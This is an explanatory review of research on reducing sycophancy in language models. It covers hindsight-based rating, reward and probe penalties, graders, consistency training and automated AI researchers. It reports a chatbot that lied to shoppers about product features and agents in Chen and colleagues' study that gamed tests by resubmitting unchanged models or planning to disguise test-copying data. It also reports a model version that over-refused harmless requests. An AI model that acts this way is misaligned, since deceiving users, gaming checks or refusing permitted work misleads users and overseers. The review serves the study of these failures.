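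Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that whether a model was right to change its answer should be judged by the evidence available at the time. A user's unsupported guess can turn out to be true, and a good reference book can be mistaken. Scoring the model by what later proved correct would hold it responsible for information it didn't have.

Matters of taste don't fit the table. A user who prefers tea can't be wrong about that, so the assistant should act on the preference and lose points for arguing with it. It should still correct a false factual claim the user makes along with the preference, such as that tea contains no caffeine.

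On contested moral questions such as the death penalty, a scorer can compare the answers an assistant gives to two users on opposite sides. Both users should get the same main considerations and, if the assistant gives a verdict, the same verdict. This turns the flip test into a training signal without requiring anyone to decide which side is right. However, an assistant could pass by answering "it depends" to everything, so the scorer must also reward useful answers.

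### Raters without a stake in the answer

A simple change is to have someone other than the user judge the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would make models less sycophantic, but the idea is still untested. Outside raters also know less about what the user wanted.

A rater with no stake may still fail to notice that a claim is false, and experts could help. Suppose ordinary raters choose the answer that endorses a false claim 55% of the time, and experts choose it 20% of the time. If experts supply one judgement in seven, the endorsing answer wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons, so the data no longer train the reward model to favour it on average. Paying for those expert judgements is a modest expense in medicine or tax law. Experts won't help with a user who asks whether she was right to stop speaking to her brother, because they don't know what he did. The assistant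 could also learn to appeal to experts' tastes, for example by producing answers that sound technical.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend more representative groups of raters and a wider range of answers to choose from. They also propose rebalancing the data, which could help. Suppose raters always choose correctly and 90% of the users' claims are valid. A reward model that learned only "agree with the user" would predict 90% of the choices. If the developer reweights the data so that half of the claims are invalid, the same rule predicts only 50%, and the reward model has to learn something about the claims themselves. Bhattacharjee and colleagues haven't trained a model on rebalanced data, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

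### Judging after the consequences

Even a careful rater has to guess whether advice will turn out well, and the assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this influence by showing raters a simulated outcome before asking for their judgement.

Their main experiment simulated an online shop where a customer needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The customer chooses among three products whose features only the chatbot can see, and after talking to the chatbot, buys one or leaves. In ordinary RLHF, the customer gives a rating at this point. In the hindsight version, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the feature. A larger language model played the customers during training and judged pairs of conversations, making 10,000 comparisons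 for each kind of task.

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to exaggerate. In one example, it claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none did, while the chatbot trained with hindsight said so truthfully. Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
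| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a company that collected ratings at the end of each conversation would have seen little difference between a chatbot that misled customers and one that served them fairly well. This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback can matter a great deal.

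The shop experiment is weaker evidence about agreement. The chatbot lied about televisions, and it would have told the same lies to anybody who wanted 8K. On a separate test of sycophancy, where lower is better, the untrained model scored 0.685. Training on immediate ratings raised the score to 0.700, and training on hindsight ratings lowered it to 0.667. Neither chatbot was trained on anything beyond the shop, so it is interesting that the scores moved in the expected directions, but the changes are small.

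The method works because the simulator doesn't base the outcome on what the chatbot said. Whether a television has a feature doesn't depend on how the chatbot describes it. But in a quarrel, the simulator would have to predict how the user's sister will react to an angry letter using only the user's description of her. If it relies on that description, the simulated outcome will favour the user's side, just as the assistant might have done. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that complicated situations will need simulations with several steps.

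Feedback given in hindsight can also reward a chatbot for being too cautious. In the study with real people, customers who bought nothing learned nothing more, so a chatbot that talked everyone out of buying would never have unpleasantly surprised anyone. The measure of actual benefit guards against this only partly, since it scores no purchase as 0 and a bad purchase as −1.

### A penalty that cancels the preference

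Developers can also leave the ratings alone and correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement with false claims. It subtracts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with one. In the notation used for the theory of amplification, m₁ and m₀ are the average exponential weights of the agreeing and the correcting answers, and the penalty multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). Agreement stays at its starting rate if the two weights are then equal:

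m₁ × e^(−βλ) = m₀

Solving for the penalty gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if agreement wasn't going to rise anyway. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to the model that ordinary RLHF would have produced. It therefore gives up as little as possible of whatever else the ratings taught.

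If 55% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and all agreeing answers share one reward while all correcting answers share another, then m₁ is e^(0.20β) and m₀ is 1. The penalty is therefore 0.20 at every level of optimisation pressure, which exactly cancels the raters' preference. At β = 10, a model that started by agreeing 30% of the time stays at 30%, whereas without the penalty it would rise to 76%. The penalty has to be precise at this pressure, because 0.10 would let agreement rise to 54% and 0.40 would push it down to 5.5%.

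When rewards vary more, the right penalty depends on β. Take the earlier example in which every agreeing answer scores 1, while one correction in a hundred is excellent and scores 3 and the rest score 0. The penalty should be about 0.83 at β = 1 and 0.19 at β = 2. At β = 3 it should be zero, because optimisation already favours the excellent corrections. Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a single penalty for all false claims. This penalty keeps average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

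The penalty is meant only to keep the model from endorsing more false claims than it did at the start. If the starting model endorsed 30% of false claims because of its earlier training, it will still endorse 30% afterwards. A developer who wants a lower rate has to set a larger penalty, and the model will then do somewhat worse on the other things the ratings reward.

The penalty also depends on a program judging, millions of times, whether a claim is false and whether the answer agrees with it. If the program misjudges which claims are false, some over-correction returns. In the example of 100 claims, mislabelling 8% of them would leave about 8 errors instead of 6, provided that the model didn't generalise from the mislabelled ones. If the program misjudges agreement, the model can learn to exploit the mistakes. For example, if the program recognises only open endorsement, the model can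 learn to call a false claim "complex and still debated" and escape the penalty. Shapira and colleagues warn of this, and they haven't yet trained a model with their penalty.

Two years earlier, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a rougher version in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a probe, a small classifier, to recognise sycophantic answers from a reward model's internal activity. They scaled the probe's score to vary about three quarters as much as the reward, then subtracted it from the reward. A chatbot wrote up to 32 pieces of feedback on each of 300 poems, and they used the adjusted reward to pick one for each poem.

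Their measure, which resembles a flip test, compares how often feedback became kinder when the user said "I really like the poem" with how often it did when the user said they disliked it. As the number of drafts grew, selecting by the original reward widened the gap between the two rates, while selecting by the adjusted reward narrowed it.

The probe penalises sycophancy without checking whether the user is right. That is less dangerous for poems than for facts, since a user's fondness for a poem is weak evidence of its quality. But choosing among 32 drafts optimises only weakly against the probe, and full training might produce sycophantic answers that the probe misses. Papadatos and Freedman left for later work the question of how much the method reduces the quality of the feedback.

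### Checking the claim before the answer

A language model can judge both a user's claim and the assistant's response to it if it does so in the right order. The grader in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' audit of preference data checks the claim first, then classifies the response. This keeps its assessment of the facts separate from the assistant's version of them. It has separate labels for contested claims, religious or value-based claims, and personal experiences that nobody else can verify, so it doesn't have to call these true or false.

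The grader matched the majority verdict of three of the paper's authors on 92% of 299 answers, although the three had discussed their disagreements before settling on verdicts. It also matched the experts' verdicts on 93% of 99 curated examples, many of them edge cases. This is good enough to measure sycophancy, but optimisation is a harsher test. Suppose the grader wrongly passes 8% of sycophantic answers and its errors are independent. If a model writes 16 sycophantic drafts, there is a 74% chance that at least one passes, and training will then favour whatever made it pass.

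This grader's main measure flags agreement that a claim doesn't deserve. The grader also labels strong challenges to valid claims as inappropriate pushback, but these don't trigger the flag. A model trained only to avoid the flag could therefore succeed by contradicting every user, so a developer using the grader as a reward would also have to penalise inappropriate pushback.

Rubrics that ask for honest criticism are easier to write than a grader that checks each claim. But in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' training experiment, they reduced inappropriate agreement by only one percentage point compared with a neutral rubric. A model can also game such a rubric by adding one mild reservation to every answer while still endorsing the user's plan.

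Such criteria can also come from the norms that AI companies publish for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec says the factual content of an answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question. The assistant may acknowledge the user's opinion but shouldn't change its own position just to agree. This is close to requiring that the model pass a flip test. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to be tactful without being dishonest, to avoid flattery and empty validation, and to respect people's right to make their own decisions. The last of these guards against one kind of over-correction.

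A norm has no effect unless training or testing enforces it. OpenAI learned this from the GPT-4o update, when its guidelines already discouraged sycophancy. Training and testing can also enforce something narrower than the norm. Willison, a programmer who collects examples of sycophancy on his blog, quotes the criteria Anthropic's classifier used to assess conversations about personal guidance: willingness to push back, positions maintained under challenge, praise in proportion to merit, and frankness. An assistant that stubbornly disputed users who were right could do well on all of these criteria.

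### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Training examples can teach a model that a user's opinion doesn't change the facts. Wei and colleagues at Google tried this in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023). They generated prompts in which a user gives an opinion about a claim, and paired each prompt with a correct answer that didn't depend on the opinion. Because the opinion didn't help predict the answer, training pushed the model to ignore it.

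After this training, the models stopped agreeing with users who endorsed plainly wrong sums. The method worked best when Wei and colleagues first removed claims the model couldn't already identify as true or false, which makes sense, because training can't teach a model to rely on knowledge it lacks. Papadatos and Freedman report that sycophancy fell by an average of 20% on survey questions about language research, with no such improvement on questions about politics or philosophy. The examples therefore don't seem to have taught the models to answer independently of the user in general.

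Consistency training doesn't need correct answers. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, asked a model a plain question and recorded its answer. Then they added a remark such as "I like answer A" and trained the model to give its original answer. In a second version, they trained the model to keep its internal activity on the shared part of the prompt close to what it had been without the remark. Both versions target the cause of a failed flip test, because a model that answers everyone as it would without knowing their opinion can't give the two managers opposite answers.

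The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally well in Google's Gemma models and in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Before training, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, avoided a wrong answer suggested by the user 49% of the time. The second version raised this to 64%. Copying the model's internal activity on the plain question into the model while it read the altered question raised it to 86%, so the training achieved less than half of the improvement that seems possible. The training did little harm to scores on a standard test of knowledge, and the first version slightly improved the scores of two larger models.

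Training the same models on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 generally gave worse results than training them on their own answers. A developer who reuses an old dataset to reduce sycophancy may therefore make a new model less capable.

The method preserves whatever the model would have said anyway. If that answer is wrong or one-sided, every user gets it, so the model has a consistent bias instead of mirroring each user. Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model could become consistently unsafe, or could learn to ignore too much of the prompt. They found little damage to its ability to follow instructions, but their test of sycophancy included only users who suggested wrong answers, so it can't show whether the model also learned to ignore users who are right, such as a nurse who corrects it about hospital routines. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad's experiments make this a serious worry,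 because the more their remedies reduced deference to users, the less responsive the models became to credible sources (a correlation of about .9).

### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for a remedy instead of choosing one of these themselves. For up to 48 hours, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed and tested training methods, and shared their results. They worked on ten kinds of failure, including sycophancy in Qwen3.5-2B, a small open model. Each method could use about half an hour on one graphics processor and no answers from a stronger model.

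Each method was scored by the share of the gap to perfect performance it closed, using a geometric mean across three tests. The best method for sycophancy scored 26.4% overall. It closed 67.7% of the gap on a test of whether feedback depends on what the user likes, and 33.3% on Reddit conflicts. The overall score implies that it closed less than a tenth of the gap on the third test, where users suggest wrong answers to factual questions. The method therefore helped most with the behaviour closest to mirroring and least with deference about facts.

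The winning method first copies the model and pushes the copy's internal activity away from a direction associated with sycophancy. It then trains the original to match the copy's outputs. When Chen and colleagues allowed only imitation of sample answers, the agents' best methods covered 4.5% with examples of any kind they could make and 6.0% with public data alone. Letting them also match a frozen copy of the model raised the result to 18.7%. In this small model, at least, the form of the training signal mattered much more than the examples. This is a single case with one run per condition, so the exact differences are uncertain.

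The improvement carried over to a test the agents had never seen, in which users build false assumptions into their questions and keep pressing them. The agents' best method also beat the best idea from experienced human researchers, although the humans got only one attempt and the agents could choose the best of about 150.

How much the training harmed the models' other abilities is harder to judge. The models generally kept their knowledge, but their ability to follow precise instructions declined for all ten failures, by up to 12 points. The check for lost abilities could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, so it ruled out a collapse but could have missed smaller losses.

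In a larger experiment by Chen and colleagues, twelve agents spent a week training a 32-billion-parameter model against ten failures at once, including sycophancy. The best acceptable version closed 16.7% of the gap to perfect behaviour on sycophancy. Another version closed 64.5%, but they rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 failed this check. Refusing a harmless request is different from disputing a correct claim, but a score that penalises only sycophancy can reward a model for either error.

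One method for reducing a related failure, lying under pressure, trains the model on pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true. For example, the model learns to correct a document that says the capital of Australia is Sydney, and to confirm one that says Canberra and carry on. A model that contradicted everything would fail half of the examples. The same design would suit training against sycophancy, with users who are right or wrong in place of the accurate and inaccurate documents.

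The agents also tried to game the tests. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. In another case, an agent planned to disguise training data that copied a test, noting that "embedding a wrong belief inline is exactly what the sycophancy_eval does". The reported results include none of the flagged methods. Even without cheating, optimisation can fit the tests too closely. When the agents had to propose more novel methods, their best one for sycophancy scored higher on the tests they were optimising but did worse in open-ended conversations, where it was barely better than no training.

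### Rephrasing the question

Changing the prompt takes far fewer resources than retraining a model. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, varied how users put their views to a model. The model was substantially more sycophantic in response to statements than to questions. Its sycophancy also increased when users sounded more certain or spoke in the first person.

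Dubois and colleagues reduced sycophancy by turning the user's statement into a question before the model answered it. For example, "I'm sure my landlord has to pay for the boiler" becomes "Does my landlord have to pay for the boiler?" This worked more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic. The user can do the rewriting, or an app can do it automatically.

Bhalla and Gligorić found a similar pattern when they varied the wording of the opinion itself. When Llama 4 Scout compared two answers, commands that sounded certain gave a score of 1.83, while questions had almost no effect. On debate topics, Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned away from the user most when the user asked a confident question, scoring −0.97. For these questions, it was about nine times as likely to say yes when the question hinted at no as when it hinted at yes.

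When the models first reasoned through the opposite assumption, Claude Opus 4.6's score on confidently worded debate prompts fell from 1.40 to 0.02, but Haiku moved even further away from users' views. Because this remedy can over-correct some models, developers would have to test it on each new one.

Rewriting a statement as a question can also remove information the assistant needs. "I've decided to leave my job, so help me write the letter" shouldn't become a question about whether to leave. Rewriting doesn't remove what the assistant has stored about the user, either. If its memory includes ten complaints about the landlord, a neutral question about the boiler won't hide which answer the user wants.
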